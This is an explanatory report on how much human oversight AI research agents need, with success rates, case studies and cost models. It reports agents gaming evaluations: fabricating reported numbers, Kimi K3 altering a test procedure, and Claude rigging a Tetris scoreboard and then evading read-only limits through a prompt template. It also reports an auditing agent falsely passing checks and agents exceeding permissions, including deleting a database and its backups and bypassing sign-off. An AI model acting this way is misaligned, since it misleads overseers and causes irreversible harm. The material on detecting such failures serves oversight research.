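The easiest check is a program that compares each number in the report with the results files. In Chen and colleagues' study, 86% of the results that didn't match their experiments contradicted logs the system had already saved, so this check would catch most of these errors in minutes. It can't catch a number the agent copied correctly from a flawed experiment.

For the weekend project, the main checks would look roughly like this. The costs are estimates.

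| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with the results files | Invented and miscopied numbers | Selection, flawed experiments | Minutes, mostly automatic |
| Count the runs in a job log the agent can't edit | Hidden reruns | Choosing among metrics within one run | Minutes |
| Score the final model on fresh questions | Memorized answers, lucky checkpoints | A model that is better by chance | Minutes of computing, plus writing new questions |
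| Train both versions again with five new seeds each | Gains due to luck | An unfair baseline, errors in shared code | 100 hours on the team's eight processors |
| Read the code and transcript | Broken baselines, stored answers, deliberate gaming | Anything the reader overlooks | Hours of an expert's time |

A team can also plant a task with a known limit on performance. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) includes a classification task in which wrong labels keep honest accuracy near 70%. The benchmark counts a much higher score without an explanation as fabrication, as it does undisclosed use of the test labels to choose a model. Checking the result takes almost no effort once someone has built the task, but it shows only how the agent behaves on that task, not whether its other results are true.

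Another AI can help with the last and most demanding check only if it gets the files. On the conference submissions in Chen and colleagues' study, AI reviewers flagged just 13.8% of the fabrications that the coding agent found. They mainly looked for contradictions within the paper and seldom compared it with the code. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested an AI detector on cases in which a system tried several methods and reported only the best. The detector caught 32% of these cases with the paper alone and 67% when it also had the code and logs, while its false alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%.

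That is still too many false alarms for routine use. If one paper in five contains such selection, a detector with these rates will be wrong about more than 60% of the papers it flags, and a person will have to check which ones.

Stricter detectors raise fewer false alarms but miss more fabrications. Chen and colleagues tried two agents as checkers on the same 30 papers, and human experts reviewed each flagged fabrication. The experts confirmed 142 of the 144 that Claude Code flagged and 270 of the 337 that Codex flagged. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for its 98.6% precision and didn't measure how many fabrications it missed. But if the two agents divided the papers into claims in a similar way, Claude Code found at most about half of the fabrications, and the true fabrication rate could be well above 21%.

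Human inspection remains the most reliable check, but faster agents don't reduce the time it takes. The three agents in ResearchArena wrote 117 papers for about $1,000 in total. If one person needs two hours to inspect a paper and its files, two people inspecting every paper would spend a combined 468 hours, or almost twelve working weeks.

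## How often people have to step in

The most detailed public figures on how often people have to correct an agent while it is working come from OpenAI's two accounts of its own researchers' coding agents, published on September 6 and November 18, 2026. According to the second, agents in October needed no intervention to finish a little under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and about a third of those that would take four to eight.

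### How OpenAI estimates success

For each task that a researcher gives an agent, OpenAI has to estimate how long a person would have needed, whether the agent succeeded, and whether anyone had to help. For the September account, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge how the tasks turned out. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, unlike most of those behind METR's time horizons.

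OpenAI also dropped tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can change the result substantially. If 20 of 100 tasks had an unclear outcome and agents succeeded at 40 of the other 80, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Interventions are also hard to count. "Use the other dataset" is a correction if the agent picked the wrong one, but a new request if the researcher has had a better idea. A researcher may step in just before the agent would have found a mistake itself, or may overlook the mistake and accept the work, in which case the classifier has to detect it.

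### Success by length and kind of task

The November account compares March with October. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without intervention, as EconoTimes reports them.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months the rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. By October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

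The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. This is likely because monitoring is mostly reading logs and recognizing familiar symptoms, while serving code has to be correct, fast, and able to fit into a large system that other people wrote.

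Some news coverage made these figures look worse or better than they are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but that 75% includes every task that an agent completed after a correction. The Rundown AI's headline *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) could refer to all research tasks of that length, but the 46% applies only to tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent.

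OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Total successes were therefore more than twice the number agents achieved alone. In October, agents succeeded without help on 35% of these tasks, so if the same proportion still held, the overall success rate would have been above 70%. This is only a rough estimate, because the proportion may have changed and OpenAI had updated its method.

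### More agents for each researcher

Meanwhile, researchers were using agents far more heavily. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization together ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

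There is a good deal of variation around the average. OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at the same time. It counts agents at each day's peak and includes subagents, so a researcher who starts one agent that launches three others would qualify.

The company also values this use at the list prices it charges customers for access to its models.

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
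|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

The September values follow from the growth rates EconoTimes gives, 62% for the median and 105% for the 90th percentile. If both accounts calculate the value in the same way, the median rose about fourfold in two months. Agents did not necessarily do four times as much work, though. OpenAI points out that researchers may have switched to more expensive models, and that changes in the models' behavior or in the scaffolds can also raise the bill. List prices also differ from OpenAI's own computing costs.

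More agents per person could lower the intervention rate even if the agents got no better. A researcher running one agent can read along and stop it at the first odd command, but a researcher running six may see only the final messages and miss errors they would otherwise have corrected. The classifier should catch some of these errors when it judges the outcome, but the previous section described how often AI reviewers miss faults.

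Researchers evidently find agents valuable even though the agents still need help with most of the longer tasks. In the November account, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, so the exact percentages mean little.

### How much of the improvement is real

OpenAI sells coding agents and had publicly set a goal for automating research, so it has an interest in good results. But it also reported a success rate of 25%, which it would be unlikely to include if it only wanted to advertise.

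The classifier is a more specific concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that measures of this kind are complex to develop and validate. Suppose it recognizes a share $s$ of the true unassisted successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the other tasks as successes. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

If $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ (invented values), a measured rate of 46% would correspond to a true rate of 45%, 35% to 31%, and 13% to only 4%. Errors like these hardly affect rates near one half but greatly inflate low ones. They would also make the improvement since March look smaller than it was.

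The change in method mainly affects comparisons between the two accounts. EconoTimes describes an updated method for comparing March with October, so the change alone should not have produced the rise between those months.

Changes in what researchers delegate could have raised the share of tasks that agents finish without help, as OpenAI warns. For example, if agents always finished 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones without help, an increase in routine tasks from 26% to 72% of the total would raise the overall rate from 23% to 46%. It is just as possible that researchers, as they come to trust their agents, hand over vaguer and harder problems of the same length, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. OpenAI's impression is that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks.

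Most of the rise is probably real. A shift as large as the one in this example seems unlikely within seven months, and agents also improved quickly on tests where nobody could choose the tasks to suit them, such as PostTrainBench and Epoch AI's board game. The levels are harder to trust than the direction, and they may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code and found that users who knew the subject well had more successful sessions and got more work out of the agent per instruction. A team with less experience than OpenAI's researchers will therefore probably have to step in more often, or miss more of the times when it should.

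OpenAI's figures also include much work that isn't research in the narrow sense, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### The "research intern" goal

In fall 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it has since reported reaching it. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

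The definition sets no success rate and no limit on direction. A system that completed one in five three-day tasks, and needed several corrections each time, would arguably qualify. By that standard the claim is quite believable. A human intern would also need some guidance over three days, and METR's reported time horizon of about a work week for recent models also supports the claim.

In October, agents finished 35% of tasks in the longer of the two bands unassisted, and that band covers at most one working day. The success rates above don't support the stronger claim many readers will take from the announcement, that a researcher can hand over a task of a few days and usually get it back finished.

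A rough extrapolation suggests that agents would finish about 25% of tasks of 8 to 16 hours without help, and 18% of tasks of 16 to 32 hours, which is two to four working days. The odds of unassisted success (successes divided by the remaining cases) fell from 0.85 for tasks of two to four hours to 0.54 for tasks of four to eight hours, and the extrapolation assumes that each further doubling in length reduces the odds by the same factor. The March figures give about 4% for tasks of 16 to 32 hours. Two points are very little to extrapolate from, but the rate of unassisted success would have to stop falling with length for agents to finish even a third of such tasks alone.

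So OpenAI probably met its goal as worded, with a system that needs a lot of supervision on its longest tasks.

### Anthropic's figures

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude had a much higher success rate, 76%, in the company's most open-ended Claude Code sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

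These results don't show that Anthropic's agents need less help than OpenAI's, because the two companies sort tasks differently. Anthropic sorts them by how open-ended they are, from trivial tasks to problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. OpenAI sorts them by length, but an open-ended question can take just twenty minutes to answer. The companies also use different judges, and nobody has compared how strict the judges are.

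One of Anthropic's examples involves a fairly long task. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would have taken a person two to three days. Claude had an unusually clear test of success, because the jobs either crashed or kept running.

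Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make some of the decisions that people now step in to make. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour in a real research session, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A copy of Claude that had been shown how the session ended then compared the answer with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better answer 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

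Anthropic picked these moments because the person had chosen badly, which favors the model. On 127 other moments where the person's choice was strong, models gave the better answer only about 20% of the time. At these two rates, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more than half the time only if researchers had chosen badly in over two thirds of such moments. The test is therefore better evidence for using Claude for a second opinion than for letting it overrule the researcher.

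Anthropic's staff were more cautious about whole projects. Only 1 of 18 employees surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model). Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Compared with senior researchers, one of the model's key weaknesses was managing itself on week-long tasks.

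A survey of 18 people is weak evidence, whatever its result. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, but Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

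Another difficulty with counting interventions is that someone who has lost track of the work can't easily correct it, so a session without corrections isn't always a good sign. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. But one described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

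Anthropic's later system cards estimate how much faster its AI development has become, which is a different question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speedup of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model. For its own assessment, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

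METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is outside evidence that agents can speed up research considerably while people are still correcting them. Outsiders can check only part of this evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The estimate of the pace of research also doesn't measure how often people stepped in.

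### Five stages in a row

Suppose a project has five stages, such as preparing data, writing the training code, running the training, evaluating the model and analyzing the results. If stage $i$ succeeds without help with probability $q_i$ and the stages are independent, the whole project succeeds without help with probability

$$P = q_1\,q_2\,q_3\,q_4\,q_5$$

If a project has five stages that would each take a person four to eight hours, and an agent completes each stage 35% of the time, it would finish about one project in 200 unassisted ($P = 0.35^5 \approx 0.005$). At Anthropic's figure of 76% per stage, it would finish about one in four.

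The one-in-200 figure is probably much too low, and OpenAI's own figures suggest why. If a four-to-eight-hour task were equivalent to two independent tasks of half the length, agents would have finished $0.46^2$, or 21%, of them in October, but they finished 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, but they finished 13%. The extrapolation used above for the research intern also gives a higher figure, about 16%, for a task as long as all five stages together.

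One reason is that success in one stage often goes together with success in the next. When a project has clear instructions and familiar code, an agent that gets through the first stage will probably get through the others. Suppose half of projects are like this, with a 65% chance of success at each stage, and the other half have only a 5% chance. The average is still 35%, but almost 6% of projects finish unassisted, about eleven times as many as before.

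An early mistake can also spoil later work. In the weekend project, test questions left in the training data would spoil every later result, even if the agent did the later stages perfectly. OpenAI's researchers usually notice such a problem before they hand over the next task, or at least have the chance to. An agent working through all five stages alone builds each stage on the output of the last, without a researcher checking in between.

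Retries help if the agent can tell it has failed. With three independent attempts per stage, the chance of getting through a stage rises from 35% to 73%, and the chance of finishing the project rises to 20%. But OpenAI judges tasks by how they ended, so the 35% already includes many cases in which the agent failed at first and recovered. The remaining failures are more likely to be ones the agent doesn't notice or keeps repeating, and further attempts would help less with those.

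A person's correction can help with these failures. Suppose a person may step in once per stage, and a correction fixes a failing stage with probability $c$. Each stage then succeeds with probability $0.35 + 0.65c$.

| Chance that a correction rescues the stage | Success per stage | Success of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 35% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 14% |
| 80% | 87% | 50% |
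| 90% | 94% | 71% |

If corrections work 80% of the time, the project succeeds about a hundred times as often as it would without them, and a successful project needs three corrections on average. This assumes that someone notices every failure before the next stage begins. Checking for failures may take that person more time than correcting them.

Stages also differ in difficulty, and a single weak one can limit the whole project. *On Jaggedness*, an essay on AI's uneven abilities, predicts that people will respond by building new sequences of tasks from steps that AI does reliably. If four stages each succeed at OpenAI's highest rate, 79%, and a fifth succeeds at its lowest, 25%, the agent finishes the project unassisted about 10% of the time. If a person does the weak stage correctly, the success rate rises to 39%. Taking over one of the strong stages instead would raise it to only 12%.

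## What people still do: setting the task, checking in and reviewing

Counts of interventions cover only the time while an agent is working. People also have to write the task and choose the measure beforehand, and review the result afterwards. A study at Nokia Bell Labs describes this work in unusual detail for one industrial project.

### Searching telecom tickets

In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (September 2026) gave agents a problem that Nokia's own engineers had already worked on. When a telecom network develops a fault, someone files a ticket, and engineers look for earlier documents about the same problem. The agents had to train a model to rank documents from a collection of about 250,000 tickets and 293,000 analyses. The score, Recall@1, is the share of 7,600 test queries for which the top-ranked document is a correct match.

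People supplied the data, starting code, scoring program, and a written description of the task and the hardware. In three of the eight campaigns, they also supplied a description of the techniques in Nokia's best system. Agents could change how the model reads the documents, which pairs of documents it trains on, and the training settings. In five of the campaigns, a single agent ran a version of Karpathy's loop. In the other three, a team of agents divided up the search and discussed results on a message board.

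| Setup | Agent | Told of Nokia's techniques | Experiments | Best Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Cursor Composer 2.5 | Yes | 17 | 0.343 |
| Single | Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 9 | 0.338 |
| Single | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 12 | 0.335 |
| Single | GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 13 | 0.324 |
| Single | Cursor Composer 2.5 | No | 33 | 0.274 |
| Team | Cursor Composer 2.5 | No | 132 | 0.265 |
| Team | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 18 | 0.240 |
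| Team | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 4 | 0.204 |

Nokia's engineers had reached 0.200 with a single fine-tuned model, 0.251 with several models combined, and 0.380 with their best system. The best agent reached 90% of that top score. It did less well on Recall@10, which counts a query as solved if a correct document is among the top ten. It scored 0.630, about 80% of the engineers' 0.783.

Min and colleagues conclude that the number of agents made little difference, but every agent working alone in the table beat every team. This may be because the solo agents started with a larger text model, and agents rarely proposed switching to another. If so, the choice of text model before the first experiment mattered more than anything the teams tried afterwards.

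The agents never tried the three main ideas in Nokia's best system: re-ranking the top results with a second model, writing extra training examples with a language model, and combining several models. Even the agents that had read about these techniques kept adjusting a single model. The agents also made changes without looking at the data first. For example, one raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were.

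The agents also needed a lot of operational help. They stopped or went idle despite instructions never to stop, until the researchers wrote a short script to restart them. They often left much of the processors' memory unused. Cursor's agent repeated experiments it had already done, and Claude sometimes debugged setup scripts instead of running experiments. GPT-OSS started its subagents only once in dozens of attempts, and often explained how to begin the run instead of beginning it.

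The whole study took ten weeks, while Nokia's engineers spent about ten months on the company's best system. The agents saved less time than this suggests, because they started from data, code and baselines that the engineers had built during those ten months. A campaign of 10 to 20 experiments cost $150 to $200 with Cursor and two to three times as much with Claude, while GPT-OSS ran on Nokia's own machines without a fee. These costs exclude the work of preparing the code and instructions. None of the three models was among the strongest available in September, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that newer agents may need less direction.

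### Writing the task and its limits

An agent can take advantage of whatever the task description leaves out. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes an October system from Sakana AI that carries a project from a task description to a finished paper, with a researcher or alone. In one project it did alone, agents had to improve a program that trains a small language model to solve competition mathematics. The instructions called for a better training algorithm but didn't say that the test procedure had to stay the same.

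In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the test so that the trained model answered each question several times and its most common answer counted. This raised the score without improving the training. The system checks each result against a list of criteria, but none covered this change, so people discovered it only when they inspected the programs by hand.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem on the same task. It followed the instructions so strictly that it never adjusted the settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its results. The Nokia team found a similar trade-off. Agents that had no list of things to vary mostly changed the learning rate and the length of training. When a list of options was built into the code, the single agents mostly switched between them and wrote little new code.

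Some limits are safer when the computer's permissions enforce them than when the instructions merely state them. In June 2026 the cloud company Lambda had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, work for two and a half days on teaching Google's model Gemma 4 to play a game like Tetris. Claude could change Gemma's prompt and settings but not its parameters. *Claude Spent $1200 Teaching Gemma to Play Tetris* (2026), a summary of a talk by Lambda's chief scientist, reports that the scoreboard soon showed 15 million points because Claude had written a simulator into the game's code that calculated the best moves for Gemma.

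The team made the game files read-only. Claude then hid a search for the best moves inside Gemma's prompt template, which could run code, so the team had to replace the template system too. The score did not measure how well Gemma played until then. The final score was 16 points, after 90 ideas and more than 400 games.

Cheating is only one reason to restrict an agent. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 AI agent incidents from two public databases into 12 failure modes, such as going beyond the request, continuing after being told to stop, and doing irreversible damage. In 453 incidents the agent had low autonomy, meaning a person took part in each step. In the other 242, the agent acted by itself between a person's decisions. All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy.

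That finding is weak evidence of how risky autonomy is, because Wang and colleagues developed their categories from both kinds of incident and public reports don't show how often failures happen. Many of the cases also involve chatbots or voice assistants, which have little in common with a training project. The study is more useful for understanding how failures change as agents do more alone. At low autonomy the failure is usually a wrong answer that a person can still reject, whereas a more autonomous agent may already have acted on it. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see the problem but had no chance to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds.

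Approval steps can fail if an agent skips them or people start approving requests without reading them. At Amazon, a coding agent fixing a bug inherited an engineer's access, which let it bypass the usual two-person sign-off. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

For the weekend project, the team could give the agent its own account, with access to the eight processors but not to the scoring script or the backups. METR found that about 700 supposedly isolated agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. This is a strong reason to both limit agents' permissions and monitor what they do.

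### Choosing the measure

*Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) says delegation is most efficient when someone can check the result against a criterion set in advance. The criterion also has to be reliable enough for an agent to learn from. In Lambda's experiment, the same prompt and settings scored 7 points in one game and 3 in the next. The team therefore required five to ten games per idea and compared the medians, and many apparent breakthroughs disappeared.

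A reliable measure can still be too narrow. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), David Chanin describes leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to work on sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal signals into features that people may be able to interpret. Chanin had built an artificial test in which the true features are known, and each experiment took about 20 minutes. Overnight, Claude raised the main score from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97 within another day, which he hadn't thought possible.

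Chanin suspects that Claude adapted its method too closely to the one artificial model used in the test. Results on real language models have been mixed so far, and a proper test of one change can cost more than $1,000 in computing. Next time, Chanin plans to give Claude several artificial models with different properties. Using several from the start should have been cheap, but the need for them was probably less obvious before Claude did so well.

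Sakana's mathematics project used two measures from the beginning. Claude Opus 4.7 chose among programs by their validation score, which rose from about 53% to 72% in the best run. Lange and colleagues then retrained the best programs with five seeds and scored them on questions the agents had never used. The best program reached 68%, compared with 48% for the starting program, so the improvement was real. In the same check, they also found that one winning program's aggressive settings sometimes made training fail altogether.

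### Deciding when to look

How often a person needs to look depends on which failures would go unnoticed otherwise. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, propose a way to sort failures that helps with this decision. Agon is a research system, presented in June, in which one agent plans experiments, others run them and another audits them. After using it in more than ten fields, its developers listed 22 kinds of failure and asked of each:

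- **How severe is it?** It may waste time and money, produce a false conclusion, or ruin a whole line of research.
- **Does a one-time change fix it?** The change can be a better prompt, or a new step in the system, such as a second agent that checks the first one's work.
- **If not, how much work is left for people?** With "Rule", a person can paste in the same instruction each time. With "Case-by-Case", every instance needs a new instruction. With "Watch", someone also has to keep monitoring the project to know that the failure has occurred.

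By this scheme, a one-time change fixes six of the 22 failures. Another four need a standard instruction, seven need a new instruction each time, and five need constant watching. The table applies the scheme to three failures from the weekend project.

| Failure | Severity | One-time fix? | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run crashes after five minutes, and the agent looks ten hours later | Wasted time | Yes, an instruction to check new runs within minutes | None |
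| The scoring script marks correct fractions as wrong | False conclusion | Partly, a second agent can try the script on answers with known marks | Case-by-Case, since the next error may involve units or rounding |
| The agent's notes warn against high learning rates, which had failed on only one of two datasets | Lost line of research | No | Watch |

Nobody needs to stay up to watch for the crash, because an agent can make the routine checks. A screenshot in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) shows a Claude Code session that ran for more than eight and a half hours, with the agent waiting 45 minutes to an hour between checks on its jobs. The scoring error is a reason for a person to read a sample of answers as soon as the first result arrives. The misleading note is the hardest to catch because nothing crashes and no number looks wrong. The team is most likely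 to notice it by checking whenever the agent abandons an approach or the score stops rising.

In a first-hand account published by O'Reilly, an agent had run 40 experiments in Karpathy's loop and kept nine changes, but nothing from the 30th to the 38th experiment had helped. This plateau led the author to search the logs and find that a linter, a program that tidies code, had been changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 every time the agent saved the file. The agent had been comparing versions of the code in its records, which didn't show what had run. Checking the running file earlier would have kept many of those experiments from being wasted.

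Long gaps between checks can also leave an agent idle. In *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), a talk about agents trying to break a training record, the speaker recalls that Claude Code was idle about a third of the time because every nine or ten hours it declared the record unbeatable and stopped until told to continue. A script like Nokia's could have sent the instruction to continue.

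Agon's categories are a useful checklist, but they come from the developers' judgment, and the paper doesn't measure how common each failure is. Some of the labels also conflict. For example, Sun and colleagues list giving up too early both as a visible failure that a checking loop can fix and as one that the system can neither see nor fix.

### Redirecting the agent

Chanin steered Claude with a text file of instructions that included a list of ideas to try. Claude read the file at the start of each round, so Chanin could add or remove ideas without interrupting an experiment. Claude once declared that an idea didn't work when a bug had kept the code from testing it. It found the mistake only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Claude also kept building on its first successes until Chanin pushed it towards different ideas. To avoid this, Chanin suggests hiding earlier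 rounds from the agent or collecting ideas in a separate session.

Claude's own ideas were among the best in the project. It found a 2010 paper on an older technique that Chanin had never heard of and adapted the method without prompting. Chanin doubts that Claude would have come up with many of the other ideas without hints, though it carried them out well once they were listed.

Other researchers also describe steering more than programming. *vibe research* (2026) reports many interventions, mostly requests for agents to explain an odd result or rethink an implementation. When one program kept running out of memory even on large processors, these questions led Codex to a setting that stored unneeded data. The researcher made only one suggestion that felt like real research, to adjust the model's probabilities for text length. At Lambda, the project lead answered a single question from Claude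 when the score stalled on the first day, and the score then rose from 7 to 9. The larger increase, from 9 to 16, came when Claude moved one key instruction next to the description of the board.

The division of work between person and agent can shift during a project. In *i stopped coding for 11 weeks and still placed 3rd on kaggle*, a contestant describes 332 sessions with a coding agent. In January the agent wrote scripts and the contestant reviewed them. By March the agent was designing the approaches while the contestant set the direction.

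Without redirection, an agent may use its whole budget on a mediocre approach. In one project, Agon's agents trained a "router", a small program that picks the best of several robot-control models for each task. For many rounds they used only one kind of data, and people had to raise the priority of a wider search repeatedly before the agents ran one. The agents also stuck with supervised training until people ordered a switch to reinforcement learning, which produced the results in the final paper. Agon itself wrote this account to showcase its abilities, so the details are less certain than the rest of Sun and colleagues' paper.

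How people present an idea may affect whether an agent tries it. Claude tested Chanin's ideas, which were on a to-do list. The Nokia researchers included their ideas only as background information, because they wanted to see what the agents would discover, and no agent tried those ideas. A team that wants a particular experiment run should probably assign it.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that lets a scientist redirect the research between rounds. The scientist questions an audit agent about what has happened so far, then chooses the next hypothesis. In a separate autonomous mode, the system chooses its own hypotheses.

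### Reviewing the result

The Agon router project also shows what can happen if nobody reviews the work before the agents move on. People had set six statistical thresholds that the results had to meet before the agents could write a paper. An auditing agent counted the results files without opening them and reported that the data had passed its checks. The other agents then drafted the paper overnight, although more than 30 results files for the supposedly best design contained only placeholders.

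People found the problem the next morning, but finding it didn't require human judgment. When they gave a single language model the same files and asked it only to decide the next step, it opened the results and immediately found that they missed the thresholds. A fresh agent could therefore do part of this review, as long as it reads the underlying files, as the stronger checks on reported results described earlier do. A program could also have rejected empty files before any paper was written.

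In a Sakana project, human researchers used The Agentic Scientist to extend error diffusion. This method trains neural networks without backpropagation, the standard way of passing errors backwards through the network. The researchers chose the question and the tests, wrote rules prohibiting hidden uses of backpropagation, and moved the method to reinforcement learning partway through. The system proposed the changes, ran the experiments and drafted the paper.

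Before submitting the paper, the researchers checked that the programs tested the stated hypotheses and that the tables matched the programs' results. After they added statistical tests, the claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one was changed to say that the two were about equal. They also removed several citations that didn't support the text and added a missing reference to the original work on error diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page.

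These corrections added words equal to 17.5% of the draft and deleted 10.7%. ALIFE, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper with one strong acceptance, one weak acceptance and one weak rejection. After the reviewers' comments, the researchers added another 32.8% and deleted 15.6%. The word counts don't measure how long these edits took, since changing a single word, such as "exceeds" to "equals", may require days of analysis.

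The Agentic Scientist also did well on some projects alone. Given a published paper and its code, it raised accuracy on an artificial test of finding facts in long documents to 98%, compared with at most 52% for simpler changes to the method. But no outside expert reviewed the papers it wrote alone, and people submitted only one paper they had worked on. The study therefore can't show how much the researchers' review improved the chance of acceptance.

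### When delegation pays

Suppose a person would need $D$ hours to do a task. Delegating it takes $S$ hours to specify the task and $C$ hours to check the result. The agent succeeds without help with probability $p$, and if it fails, repairing the work takes a share $r$ of the original $D$ hours. On average, delegation saves the person time if

$$S + C < D\,[1-(1-p)\,r]$$

The right-hand side is the most time a person can spend on specifying and checking before doing the task alone would be quicker. The table shows this limit, calculated from OpenAI's October success rates and, for the longest task, the rough extrapolation from the previous section.

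| Time to do the task oneself | Unassisted success | Limit if a failure means starting over | Limit if a repair takes half the original time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 46% | 1.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 6 hours | 35% | 2.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 24 hours | 18% | 4.3 hours | 14.2 hours |

Longer tasks leave more time for writing instructions and checking results, even though agents fail at them more often. In March, OpenAI's success rates were 23% on three-hour tasks and 13% on six-hour tasks. At those rates, someone who had to start over after each failure could have used only about 40 minutes per attempt on a three-hour task, or 47 minutes on a six-hour one, before it would have been faster to do the task themselves. Writing clear instructions and reading the result could easily take longer than that.

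Suppose the weekend project would take a researcher 24 hours of work. Writing the task and locking the scoring script takes three hours, and checking the code and the report takes six. If repairs take half the original time, delegation saves about five hours on average. It stops saving time once repairs take more than about three quarters of the original time.

Missed failures can cancel the time saved by delegating. If checks miss a share $m$ of the failures, and each missed failure later adds $L$ hours of work, delegating takes $(1-p)\,m\,L$ more hours on average. In the weekend project, suppose the checks miss one failure in five and the team loses 40 hours each time because it built on a false result. That adds an average of 6.6 hours, which is more than delegation saved. Skipping the six hours of checking would make sense only if errors were quick to fix later.

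Some of the preparation is reusable. Nokia's researchers wrote their restart script and task description mostly once and reused them in many campaigns. If a team needs 20 hours to set up a reliable scoring program and safe permissions, that is almost as long as doing a single 24-hour project by hand, but only two hours per project over ten projects.

The calculation counts hours of human attention and leaves out calendar time. An agent can work through the night, so a team may accept putting in more of its own hours to get a result sooner. Nokia's ten weeks and ten months are calendar times, and unless we know how many hours people worked, we can't tell whether delegation saved labor.

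If nobody would otherwise have done the work, the result only has to be worth the time people spend specifying, checking and repairing it. Chanin would run such searches even if 90% of the apparent gains turned out to be noise, as long as the rest included a real insight, but someone still has to check which gains are real.
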